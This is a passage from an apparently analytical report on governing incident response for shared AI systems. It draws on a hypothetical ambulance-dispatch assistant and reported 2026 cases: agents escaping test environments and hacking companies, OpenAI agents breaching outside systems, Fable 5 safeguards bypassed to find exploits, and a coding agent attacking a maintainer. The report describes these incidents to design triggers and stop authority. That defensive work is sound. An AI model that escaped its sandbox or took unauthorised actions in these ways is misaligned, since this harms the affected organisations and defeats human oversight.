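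Under the membership test, OpenAI and Services Australia should have been talking in August. Services Australia had the switch and the service, and OpenAI had nearly all the evidence. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reported that, even after the email, the government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until officials held a technical briefing with OpenAI on 22 September. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had waited because it wanted more facts. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

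Hearing late about an incident is not enough to make someone a member. The Prime Minister's office heard late, but it controlled no switch and held no evidence. When a member of the responsible minister's staff asked whether the agency had involved the AI Safety Institute, the agency's security chief replied that it had first worked on verification and mitigation. The staffer suggested briefing the institute soon, "as we will get asked when they were advised". That is a reason to keep the institute informed as an observer. It would have had a stronger claim to a role as an on-call specialist if it could have helped the agency interpret the agent's behaviour.

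According to Tom's Hardware, the government's later taskforce consists entirely of public bodies. That membership suits its job of reviewing government processes, but would not have suited responding to the incident, because none of those bodies held OpenAI's records.

### Irregular: the contractor that could compare

Irregular tests unreleased AI models for several developers. In spring 2026, a fault in one of its test environments gave models unintended internet access, and they broke into real companies' systems. The earliest incident took place in April, but Anthropic found it only in July, when OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted it to check its own records (Willison, 2026). Two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models had entered told Anthropic they had detected nothing (*PBS's Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*).

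OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that Irregular had told it on 29 July about an incident involving OpenAI's models and had mentioned related incidents at other developers. Anthropic disclosed its own incidents on 30 July. *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026) reports that Meta also learned of its case from Irregular and confirmed it on 5 August. Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. It had notified those companies but saw no need for a public announcement because it believed the incidents had done no harm (Engadget, *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*).

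Irregular says that it informed the relevant developers in late July and that all four companies had disclosed the same issue. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, points out that the public had meanwhile heard of what seemed to be separate breakouts at different companies. The difference affects the remedy, because a single faulty environment is a reason to repair that environment, not to examine each model as if four developers had lost control of theirs.

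Irregular qualifies under the membership test on two grounds, because it could disable the faulty evaluation and was in the best position to compare what had happened across its customers. A list of only developers, providers, deployers and hosts could easily have left it out, since its role was testing. B is in the same position in the dispatch example.

Irregular also had reasons to stay quiet. In August, The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* reported that the company had declined to say whether the fault affected clients beyond the three then known. Irregular explained in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it had waited for all relevant customers to comment publicly, although Google's confirmation came weeks later. It also called for clearer ways to coordinate across organisations and for terms on sharing model transcripts to be agreed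 in advance. Membership would have put Irregular in the same meeting as its customers, but confidentiality terms would still have determined what it could tell them.

### Deputies, contacts and shared seats

Each core member should name a representative and enough deputies, at least two, to cover nights, holidays and illness. A deputy needs the same authority as the representative. If B's deputy has to wake a director before turning off the assistant, the director is the real contact and should be on the list.

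The contact should be a telephone or pager that someone on duty answers at any hour. The attack on Hugging Face ran over a weekend, and the company afterwards changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day. Services Australia had a round-the-clock security operations centre, but OpenAI's email went to a different inbox. Members should occasionally call the numbers without warning. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends quarterly tabletop exercises, and members could use these to check whether any contacts have changed jobs.

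Outsiders also need an address to write to, and the duty staff should read every message sent there. The Australian minister responsible for the agency said its public inbox received hoaxes, so staff need a quick way to sort the messages. They could ask the sender for a detail that they can check against their own records. OpenAI's email would have passed this check because it mentioned a small test file that the agent had created on the server.

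The members should also arrange the specialists' tools beforehand. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company used an open-weight model on its own machines instead. In the dispatch example, the most valuable specialist may be a clinician, since someone has to judge whether a breathing complaint deserved a higher priority. The clinician needs access to patient records at all three services, which is hard to arrange during an incident.

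Giving each ambulance service its own seat works with three services but would not with 60. By October 2026 OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, and a call with all of them would have been little use for making decisions. Small deployers can elect one representative, with a deputy from a different service so that one local emergency does not occupy both. The representative passes on warnings, collects reports and speaks for the group about staffing and workload. Each service keeps its own switch and remains responsible for its own patients.

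When services share a seat, their representative's experience may not be typical of the group. C3's staff, for example, never use the abbreviation that triggers the fault, so a representative from C3 could honestly report that the assistant was working well. Any service with evidence of harm should therefore be able to join the call directly. Services with very different fallback arrangements, such as an air ambulance service and a group of road crews planning how to cover one another's calls, should not share a seat.

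### Three objections

A large body is likely to be slow. Every extra member has to be found, briefed and heard, and makes it more likely that an organisation will ask for time to consult its lawyers. Separating core members from specialists and observers is meant to limit this, but the dispatch core would still have six organisations. More importantly, emergency steps need not wait for the body. When the UK's AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers during its own tests on 28 July 2026, it contained the activity within about an hour of detection, according to OpenAI. The institute did not tell OpenAI, whose model was among those involved, until 3 August.

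In the Medicare and Irregular cases, the delays arose because OpenAI held its information for four weeks, an email sat unread, and a contractor deferred to its customers' schedules. No group met, so a crowded meeting did not cause the delays, but the cases also don't prove that a larger group would have been faster. They do suggest that leaving an organisation out can cause a longer delay than hearing from it.

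The second objection is that the developer has an interest in how others judge its fault. OpenAI's first public statement about Hugging Face said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. Two weeks later, an OpenAI engineer told a conference that staff had not realised their models had broken out a second time until Hugging Face disclosed the attack, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The two accounts do not flatly contradict each other, because OpenAI's own alert on 19 July did find activity on its network, but the first was more favourable to the company. OpenAI also asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period leaves out the observations in late May and the response that began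 on 5 July.

Fortune noted that many of the key events fell within those seven days, so there was also a practical reason for the choice. OpenAI disclosed the earlier failures in its own technical report, which described warning signs that it had missed or failed to act on. Those warning signs became the main point of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Excluding the developer would be a poor solution, because the services would lose the organisation that can restore the old model version and would be in the Australian government's position before its technical briefing. A better arrangement gives A a full part in containment and repair but no control over the scope of the investigation into the cause. Members with less at stake could set that scope, and B and H could preserve copies of their records before A changes anything. Other members also have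 an interest in the findings. B wrote the instructions that the model receives, and C1 might prefer the investigation to find a software fault rather than a supervisor who had ignored complaints.

The last objection, a reasonable one, is that people speak less freely when a regulator is listening. Australia's prime minister announced that an inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, and Irregular, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic did not answer The Record's questions about possible legal action and contact with the police. An engineer at B who suspects that her change caused the late ambulances may well say nothing if the regulator is on the call.

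Keeping regulators away does not by itself produce candour. No regulator was present when OpenAI decided to wait for more facts, or when Irregular declined to answer questions. The regulator can stay out of the working calls in which engineers compare theories about the fault, and join when the members need its consent for a decision. It would receive the facts relevant to that decision, and the members would still file any report the law requires. The arrangement also protects the regulator, which would find it awkward to criticise a plan after listening to the members draw it up. Some engineers will still hold back, because the regulator may later ask for the record of the working calls.

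## Setting the triggers for joint action

The members of an incident body have to agree on what will trigger joint action. A convening trigger calls the members to a meeting and leaves the AI system running as before. An operating trigger changes how the system runs, for instance by turning off one function or by making a person check every proposal. An agreement should distinguish between the two because they need different amounts of evidence.

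### Calling a meeting and changing the system

In the dispatch example, a needless call occupies six people on duty for perhaps half an hour, but shutting down the assistant needlessly moves three control rooms to radio and paper and makes some patients wait longer. C1 should therefore be able to call the others after three late ambulances, even if it doesn't know whether the assistant contributed to the delays. Turning off the assistant's priorities for breathing complaints should require stronger evidence, such as a clinician's finding that the assistant ranked a very sick patient too low.

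If the same condition triggered both the call and the shutdown, the members would have to set it high enough to prevent needless shutdowns, and calls would come late. People would also hesitate to call. A duty manager who knows that her call will switch off the assistant at two neighbouring services will probably wait for another late ambulance before making it.

Emergency steps still need not wait for a meeting, and the members can agree in advance on the conditions for taking them.

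### Four kinds of trigger

Realised harm is the simplest kind of trigger, but it prompts joint action only after someone has been hurt. For the dispatch assistant, it could be any patient who died or got worse after a late arrival, if the assistant had proposed the priority. The trigger should depend on whether the assistant was involved, not whether it was to blame, since ambulances run late for many reasons.

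A dangerous event can justify a call before any harm occurs. The assistant might start sending ambulances without a dispatcher's approval, or developer A might discover that an intruder had altered the model. OpenAI's staff saw such an event in late May 2026, when agents reached the internet without permission, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

Several small incidents with one cause are a third kind of trigger. For example, C1 has two late arrivals and C2 has one, each service blames traffic, and all three calls contain the same abbreviation. No single case would cause much concern. The break-ins during Irregular's tests followed this pattern, because one faulty test environment caused incidents at four developers.

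The last kind of trigger is an abnormal change in a rate. Dispatchers at C1 might override 5 per cent of the assistant's proposals in a normal week and 9 per cent this week. Something has changed, even though no single override is an incident and many are probably sensible corrections.

Members can use the normal rate of an event to judge how unusual a cluster is. Suppose, for illustration, that C1 normally has one late arrival at a very sick patient every four days, and that these arrivals are independent. Three or more will then happen by chance in about 1.4 per cent of two-day periods, or two to three times a year. A cluster of that size justifies a telephone call, but it happens by chance much too often to justify a shutdown.

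Combining the figures from all three services does not necessarily help. If C2 and C3 have the same normal rate as C1, the three together would average 1.5 late arrivals in two days, and four or more would occur by chance 6.6 per cent of the time. The combined signal is weaker than C1's own because C3 has no fault and adds only noise. Counting only late arrivals after breathing complaints would work better, but somebody would first have to suspect that the fault involves those calls. The members should probably watch each service's rate as well as the total.

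Rates are not useful triggers for very rare events. According to Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, which relays an article sponsored by a security vendor, one AI laboratory disclosed six incidents of agents escaping control in 141,006 evaluations. At that rate, roughly one in 23,500, a small developer might go years without seeing any, so a single occurrence should be enough for a call.

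### A study of when to escalate

Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, worked out triggers for a related decision: when an AI incident in one country should go to international coordination. The setting differs from a joint body for one system, but in both cases someone with partial information has to decide whether to bring in others. The team reviewed AI laws and the incident rules of fields such as public health, nuclear safety and finance. It reduced 27 candidate considerations to eight criteria, which an assessor works through in order:

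1. Was an AI system a cause? The assessor discards the incident only when reasonably confident that it was not. Doubtful cases stay in while someone investigates.
2. Is the system in scope? Some laws exclude military uses, for example. The framework itself proposes no exclusions.
3. Has one of three emergencies occurred? These are expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; the uncontained theft of a dangerous model's weights; and a developer's inability to confirm that it can correct or shut down its system. Any of them means immediate escalation, whether or not harm has followed.
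4. Does the incident share a cause with earlier ones? The assessor looks back about 30 days for a technical cause such as a common model, 60 days for similar uses or users, and 90 days for the same behaviour in different models. Related incidents then count as one, with their harm added together.
5. Has harm of a recognised type reached level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic) on a five-level scale? If so, the incident escalates.
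6. Does the spread of the harm require international action? Confirmed harm in two countries is enough. Harm that is still spreading across borders also escalates if containment needs action abroad or the harm is irreversible, and otherwise leads to an alert.
7. Does permanent harm in one country have consequences in others? If so, the incident escalates even though it has stopped spreading.
8. Did people narrowly avoid severe harm, from a failure that could recur at other developers or in other countries? This leads to an alert, which provides information or support without a full mobilisation. Anything left over is discarded.

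For the seventh criterion, Gomez and colleagues define D as the share of the earlier state that nobody can recover, from 0 (full recovery) to 1 (no recovery). They estimate D separately for halting the harmful process, regaining control of the system, restoring the model and its data, and restoring the condition of society. Since nobody knows these values at the start, the first decision uses the worst value that the early evidence allows. Separate estimates are useful for ambulances too. B may be able to restore the old model version within an hour, but a team that looked only at the software would call the incident minor even if a patient had died.

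The team then applied the criteria to ten real incidents:

| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage against critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate |
| Thousands of users made sexualised images of real people, including minors, with xAI's Grok, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour | Escalate |
| Researchers got into an exposed database of Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes and found about 1.5 million access tokens | Alert |
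| About 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts; reports of deaths and hospital admissions followed | Escalate |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution | Alert |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged ricin plot in which nobody had confirmed a role for AI | Discard |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI systems to identify targets | Discard |
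| OpenAI allegedly did not alert the authorities to the violent conversations of a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funded influence campaigns that used AI to mass-produce false news | Escalate |
| A network of more than 280 websites planted Russian propaganda where AI developers would collect it as training data; ten chatbots repeated it in 33 per cent of an auditor's tests | Escalate |

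Five incidents escalated, two led to an alert and three dropped out. These counts do not measure how accurate the criteria are, since the team chose several incidents as difficult cases and had no independent verdict to compare with its own. Oddly, the team discarded the military targeting incident under a military exclusion, although its second criterion excludes nothing. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might have judged some cases differently, and recommend exercises with several kinds of organisation.

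The more useful result is a set of four design patterns that can make a reporting system miss incidents.

If joint action requires confirmed harm, an organisation that knows about an incident may have nothing to report until it is too late. A developer whose weights have been stolen knows about the theft but usually cannot see what the thief does with them. In the dispatch example, B has the same difficulty because it never learns how the patients fared. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, recommend working out who can observe each stage of an incident and setting the triggers accordingly. For the six organisations, the triggers could be a failed test at A, a jump in overrides at B, a rise in errors at H and a late arrival at any of the services.

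The second pattern is assessing each incident separately, which would have hidden the harm in the Grok case because each user's images might have fallen below the threshold. Gomez and colleagues think a single company can reliably check only for shared technical causes. Matching similar uses, or similar behaviour in different models, requires a central body with data from several companies. That is a fairly strong argument for a joint body, if its members agree on common definitions and what data they will share. Even complete sharing would not have revealed the Russian influence campaigns, which left no signal in any developer's systems. Intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors found them.

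The third problem is thresholds that nobody can test quickly. One of the EU's categories of serious incident is an "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". A duty manager on a night shift could not quickly decide whether that had happened. Gomez and colleagues recommend agreeing on measurable substitutes beforehand and testing them on real cases. The International Health Regulations, under which countries notify the World Health Organization of outbreaks, are a practical model. Four named diseases always require notification. For any other event, officials answer four questions, such as whether it is serious and whether it is unusual, and notification is required if at least two answers are yes. The ambulance services and their suppliers could agree on a few events that always lead to a call and a few questions to decide whether other events should.

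The fourth pattern is looking for separate events when the harm is ongoing. The psychological harm in the table, for example, has no start date. Gomez and colleagues would set a baseline and a tolerance, then act when the rate jumps above the baseline, stays high for a set period or crosses a fixed limit. This requires continuous monitoring, but developers have so far published only occasional snapshots. It also requires a sound baseline. If the assistant had ranked some breathing complaints too low since its first day, the baseline would include the fault and no alarm would go off. Comparing with the years before the assistant was introduced would help, if the services kept good enough records.

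### What the law counts as serious

Legal reporting thresholds seem convenient as triggers because companies must watch for them anyway, but the thresholds differ widely between laws. California's SB 53 applies to developers of the largest models, the EU AI Act requires reports of serious incidents with high-risk systems, and the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers technology failures at financial firms.

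| | SB 53 | EU AI Act, Articles 3(49) and 73 | DORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Banks, insurers and other financial firms |
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | 17 January 2025 |
| Harm or disruption that counts | Death or injury from stolen or altered weights or from loss of control; harm from a "catastrophic risk" | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | Disruption of a critical service that also crosses set limits, such as 10 per cent of clients, 24 hours or €100,000 |
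| Danger without harm | Only a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | Not by itself | Disruption counts even if no customer suffers lasting harm |
| Small incidents added together | No | No | Yes, if they share an apparent cause within six months |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | 4 hours after the firm classes the incident as major, and at most 24 hours after it notices |

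SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also result from certain causes, such as help with a weapon or an autonomous cyberattack. The dispatch fault involves no theft, deception or loss of control, so three deaths would not bring it under the law. If a qualifying incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

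The AI Act comes much closer to the ambulance case. A single death is enough, even if the AI system led to it only indirectly, and the Act's list of high-risk uses includes the dispatch of emergency services. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The Act calls both B, which supplies the system, and A, which supplies a general-purpose model, "providers", but Article 73 would put the reporting duty on B. A might have a separate duty under Article 55, which since August 2025 has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

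Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act requires a company to report a near miss alone. Under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, a near miss can appear in the reports on a serious incident. Gomez and colleagues point out that this information might arrive only in a four-weekly update, or in a final report up to 60 days after the incident ends.

DORA offers the most useful model for joint triggers, although it does not apply to ambulance services. Its thresholds are mostly numbers that staff can check, and firms must look every month for small incidents that together amount to a major one. But each firm adds up only its own incidents. Under a similar rule, C1 would find its three late arrivals, while C2 would disregard its single one. The joint body would need to apply the rule to all members' incidents combined.

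A long window for comparing incidents is also of little use if the records have not been kept. The host may keep prompts and answers for 30 days or not at all. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga points out that many organisations keep logs for 90 days, while Google took about four months to confirm Gemini's break-ins. Members who want to look back six months need to keep the relevant records for at least that long.

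Legal thresholds work better as a backstop than as convening triggers. Anything that a member must report to an authority should prompt a call, but the members should usually have spoken long before. C1's three late arrivals occurred over two days, while the law may allow 15 days for a report. A call can also start the time limit for reporting, because Article 73 counts the days from when the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the serious incident. B's lawyers may therefore be wary of a meeting in which C1 describes a death. The agreement can reduce the temptation to stay away by requiring members to join any call, but it can't remove it.

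### The US definitions of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents that arise while organisations train or evaluate AI agents. The document's title uses "super intelligence" (SI), the administration's term for AI. According to ExecutiveGov, a recent executive order directs US agencies to use the term in official communications and in documents that no statute governs. The Russian technology site iXBT gives the order's number as 14434 in *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026).

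The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one or more agents taking "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These policies, controls and measures may be explicit or implicit, but they must be meant to set the limits of the task or ensure human oversight. A "near-miss" is an event that presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident but did not become one. Neither definition requires anyone to be hurt, which makes them more useful for early warning than most of SB 53 or the AI Act. The National Law Review lists some of the agencies' examples, including agents that move physical equipment without permission, contact outsiders or make unauthorised payments.

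The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* explains that "uninstructed" means neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take the action. An agent that obeys a prompt injection has therefore followed an instruction, so the event is not a control incident. The same applies to a model in which someone has hidden a backdoor. In an earlier exercise, described by SecurityWeek, CISA used a broader test that applied regardless of who had instructed the system. Like the definition in CISA's playbook, that test required danger to systems and data, but the incident also had to disrupt the AI system's behaviour enough to require intervention.

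Excluding attacks makes sense because the agencies want developers to learn why agents depart from their tasks of their own accord, and including attacks would make those causes harder to identify. NIST also plans separate guidance for attacks. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, although they may also apply to deployers.

The definition would cause problems if a joint body used it as the trigger for meeting. In the Japanese warehouse scenario, the unauthorised shipment is a control incident only if planted text caused it, and C needs the other companies to find that out. B could decline to meet, saying in good faith that it had seen an unexpected command and that the definition therefore did not apply, even though the goods would be gone whatever the cause.

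The members could not count on settling the question quickly. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports from the May workshop that conventional monitoring of networks, devices and identities may miss prompt injection. The sponsored article that Lebanon24 relays similarly objects that investigators often don't know an agent's intent when an incident occurs, and have only its identity, permissions and record of actions. In TechRadar, Mitiga's executive calls the exclusion a blind spot. Both companies sell security products to deployers and would benefit from a broader definition, but the practical point seems right.

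Gomez and colleagues rejected intent as a criterion because it does not determine whether an incident needs coordination, and because people can rarely establish it in the first hours. They note that the International Health Regulations apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate.

The dispatch fault would fall outside the October definition for another reason. No attacker is involved, but the assistant has not escaped any control either. It has done its assigned task badly. A convening trigger should therefore describe what people can observe, such as an action that no member authorised or an unexplained run of poor proposals. Members can still use the October terms later, when they classify the incident or report it to the agencies. They should ask early in the first call whether an attack is possible, since an attacker might be reading their messages, but the decision to meet should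 not depend on the answer.

### How many members it should take to call

The members also have to decide whether one of them can convene the body or several must agree. To compare these rules, suppose for illustration that each of the six organisations independently has a 0.6 probability of noticing a real fault and a 0.02 probability of raising a false alarm in any given month.

If any one member may call, the body misses a fault only when all six miss it. The probability of that is 0.4 multiplied by itself six times, or about 0.004, so the rule catches 99.6 per cent of faults. The chance that nobody raises a false alarm in a month is 0.98 to the sixth power, or 0.886, which leaves an 11.4 per cent chance of a false call. For the stricter rules, one adds up the probabilities that exactly two, three or more members notice:

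| Members who must agree | Real faults that lead to a call | Chance of a false call in a month |
|---|---|---|
| One | 99.6% | 11.4% |
| Two | 95.9% | 0.57% |
| Three | 82.1% | 0.015% |
| Four | 54.4% | 0.0002% |

A four-member rule almost never triggers a needless call, but it misses nearly half of the real faults. The one-member rule produces a false call in one or two months a year. If there is one real fault a year, the one-member rule is better as long as missing a fault is worse than about three needless calls. If there is one every ten years, missing a fault has to be worse than about 30 needless calls. Thirty half-hour calls with six people take 90 hours of staff time, which is modest when the alternative is late ambulances.

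The two-member rule has a stronger case. It lowers detection by less than four percentage points and removes nearly all the false calls. With one fault a year, the one-member rule is better only if a missed fault is worse than about 35 false calls. That still seems likely for an ambulance service. For a shared system that does less urgent work, the two-member rule might be better if the independence assumption held.

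It does not hold in the dispatch example, because the organisations see different things. C1 might notice the fault with probability 0.6 and C2 with probability 0.2, while C3, A, B and H have almost no chance of noticing it. A one-member rule would then lead to a call 68 per cent of the time, a two-member rule 12 per cent and a four-member rule almost never. This is the best reason to let any member convene the body. Only one member may have any evidence, and C1 should not need to persuade C3, whose assistant is working well, before it can ask B to look at the logs.

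Blind spots that all the members share affect the figures differently. Suppose that no member can notice 30 per cent of faults, perhaps because everyone relies on the same summary from B. To keep the average at 0.6, each member must notice the remaining faults with a probability of about 0.86. The one-member rule now catches 70 per cent of all faults, down from 99.6, and the four-member rule catches 67 per cent. Changing the number of votes required makes hardly any difference, so the members would do better to find another source of evidence. A clinician could, for example, review a random sample of calls every week without seeing how the assistant had ranked them.

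False alarms can also share a cause. During a heatwave, ambulances run late at all three services, and three duty managers may suspect the assistant on the same night. The very small figures for the three-member and four-member rules are therefore too low. Under the one-member rule, shared causes reduce the number of calls, because several alarms on one night lead to only one call.

The case for a one-member rule applies only to convening, because stopping the assistant has different drawbacks. A few limits would also reduce the burden of calls. The first call could include only the member that raised the alarm, the chair and B, and last 15 minutes unless they find a reason to bring in the rest. The caller should say what it has seen and what it needs from the others, but should not have to show that the AI system is at fault.

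The members should record needless calls and adjust their thresholds if there are too many, but they should not blame whoever made the calls. International aviation rules state that accident investigations exist to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, and Gomez and colleagues consider that principle essential to getting enough reports of near misses. If criticism after a false alarm halved each member's probability of reporting a real fault, from 0.6 to 0.3, the one-member rule would catch 88 per cent of faults and the four-member rule only 7 per cent.

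## Who may stop the AI system

Stop authority is the right to suspend or restrict an AI system or one of its functions. It is different from the technical ability to do so and from a duty to do so. In a shared system, different organisations may hold the right, the ability and the duty.

### Ability, right and duty

Host H can stop the assistant at all three ambulance services within minutes by shutting down its machines. But if its contract with provider B allows this only for unpaid bills and security threats, H has no right to stop the assistant over late ambulances, and probably no duty to do so either. The regulator of ambulance services may have the right to forbid the assistant, but it cannot shut the assistant down itself, so its order has no effect until B, H or the services carry it out.

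C1 has the ability and the right to turn off the faulty assistant in its own control room without asking anyone. It also has a duty to do so, because it owes its patients a safe service. The same fault affects C2, but C1 can only telephone C2 about it.

Each mismatch causes a different delay. An engineer at H who can stop the assistant, but does not know whether she may, will call a lawyer first. A regulator with the right to stop it but no switch has to find someone who can carry out its order. A service with a duty to stop using the assistant might discover that B built it into the call-taking software without a separate off switch, so the service has to close the whole application. The members can settle questions of permission by contract, but a missing switch is an engineering problem best solved before anyone buys the system. In September 2026 Oregon's governor ordered the state to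 develop safeguards for its AI purchases, including consideration of a "kill switch" for certain systems, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act divides the ability and the duty to stop a high-risk system between its provider, here B, and its deployer, here the ambulance services.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, these people must be able to disregard or reverse its output, decide not to use it in a particular situation, and bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. For the assistant, a safe state could mean that waiting calls keep their details and their place in the queue.

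Under Article 20, if the provider, B, has reason to consider that the assistant does not comply with the Act, B must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and inform the deployers. If the assistant also presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, B must immediately investigate the causes, together with any deployer that reported the problem, and inform the authorities.

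Article 26(5) requires deployers to monitor the system. If they have reason to consider that using it according to its instructions may present such a risk, they must suspend its use and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act.

Like the Act's reporting duty, these duties will apply to emergency dispatch from 2 December 2027. Under them, C1 would warn B and the authority, and B would then warn C2 and C3. Whether B passes on the warning depends largely on its judgement of its own product. None of the three articles applies to H, or to A as the supplier of a general-purpose model.

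Article 26(5) also requires suspension whether or not staff can cope with the manual work, which could be dangerous on a night when C2 is two dispatchers short. The Act leaves some room for judgement, because its definition of risk, taken from EU product law, covers dangers beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's intended purpose. A service could argue that a faint suspicion does not reach that level, but it would be better to discuss the point with the authority beforehand.

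### Measures short of a full shutdown

Stopping part of a system often prevents most of the harm. An early statement of the options is *Deployment Corrections* (2023), in which O'Brien, Ee and Williams described what a developer can do if a model proves dangerous after release. It can restrict particular users, limit how often people use the model, remove capabilities or features, prohibit certain uses, or shut the model down. For the dispatch assistant, the options might be:

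| Measure | Who can apply it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend the assistant at C1 only | C1 or B | C2 keeps the fault |
| Have a clinician check every low priority for a breathing complaint | Each service | Takes clinicians away from other work |
| Turn off proposed priorities for breathing complaints | B | Does not help if the fault affects other complaints |
| Go back to the earlier model version | B, if A still offers it | Brings back the old version's faults, and B's current instructions may not suit it |
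| Turn the assistant off at all three services | B or H | Three control rooms go over to radio and paper together |

A limit on use would do little here, because every caller needs an answer. A limit makes more sense for an AI agent that places orders or moves money, because capping its actions per hour also caps the damage.

The narrower measures require some idea of where the fault lies, and they must be in place before the incident. Nobody can go back to a version that A has deleted, and B cannot turn off one function if its engineers never separated that function from the rest.

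### When stopping pays

Suppose a fault does harm h for every hour the assistant keeps running, and an hour of manual work does harm m through delays and extra staffing, whether or not there is a fault. If the probability of a fault is p, leaving the assistant on does an average harm of p × h an hour, so stopping it does less harm when p is greater than m/h. With h = 10 and m = 2, the threshold is 20 per cent. The members should therefore stop the assistant when they put the probability of a fault above 20 per cent, even if they think it is probably working.

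People with the same evidence can disagree about when to stop the assistant because they bear different shares of the losses. Suppose developer A would bear all 10 units of harm from a fault, through lawsuits and lost reputation, but only 0.5 of the 2 units lost to manual work. It would stop the assistant once the probability of a fault reached 0.5/10, or 5 per cent, and the dispatchers who had to do the manual work would think it had stopped too soon. A developer can also be too slow. If it bore only 1 unit of the harm, its threshold would be 50 per cent. If it also lost fees worth 0.6 units an hour by stopping, the threshold would be 110 per cent, so it would leave the assistant on even if it were certain of the fault.

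The services differ from one another too. Suppose that, each hour, manual work does 2 units of harm at each service, while the fault does 10 at C1, 2 at C2 and none at C3. C1 should stop using the assistant once the probability of a fault reaches 20 per cent. C2 would gain nothing by stopping even if the fault were certain, and C3 would only lose. If B turned the assistant off everywhere, it would prevent 12 units of harm from the fault but cause 6 through manual work, which is worthwhile only if the probability is above 50 per cent. At 30 per cent, the best of these choices is to stop at C1 alone, which a vote for or against a general shutdown would not include as an option.

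Partial measures also let C1 act earlier than it could if it had to choose between a full shutdown and no action, and they make a full shutdown necessary less often. Suppose B can turn off the priorities for breathing complaints at C1 at a loss of 0.4 an hour, and any fault is equally likely to lie entirely within that function or entirely in the rest of the assistant. The measure then prevents 5 × p of harm on average, so it is worthwhile once p reaches 8 per cent. Turning off the rest of the assistant prevents another 5 × p at a further loss of 1.6, so it is worthwhile once p reaches 32 per cent.

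The calculation is more useful in preparation than during an incident, when nobody will know these numbers precisely. If the members work through it together, they may find that they disagree about how serious the drawbacks of manual work are, not about how reliable the assistant is. A duty manager can also follow "stop at one chance in five" more easily than "stop if the risk is unacceptable". It may still seem wrong to put a death and an hour of overtime on the same scale.

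### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government got a commercial AI model withdrawn worldwide with a single letter. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report.

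Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department at 5.21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models, including the company's own foreign employees. It gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everybody that night. Its other models stayed available.

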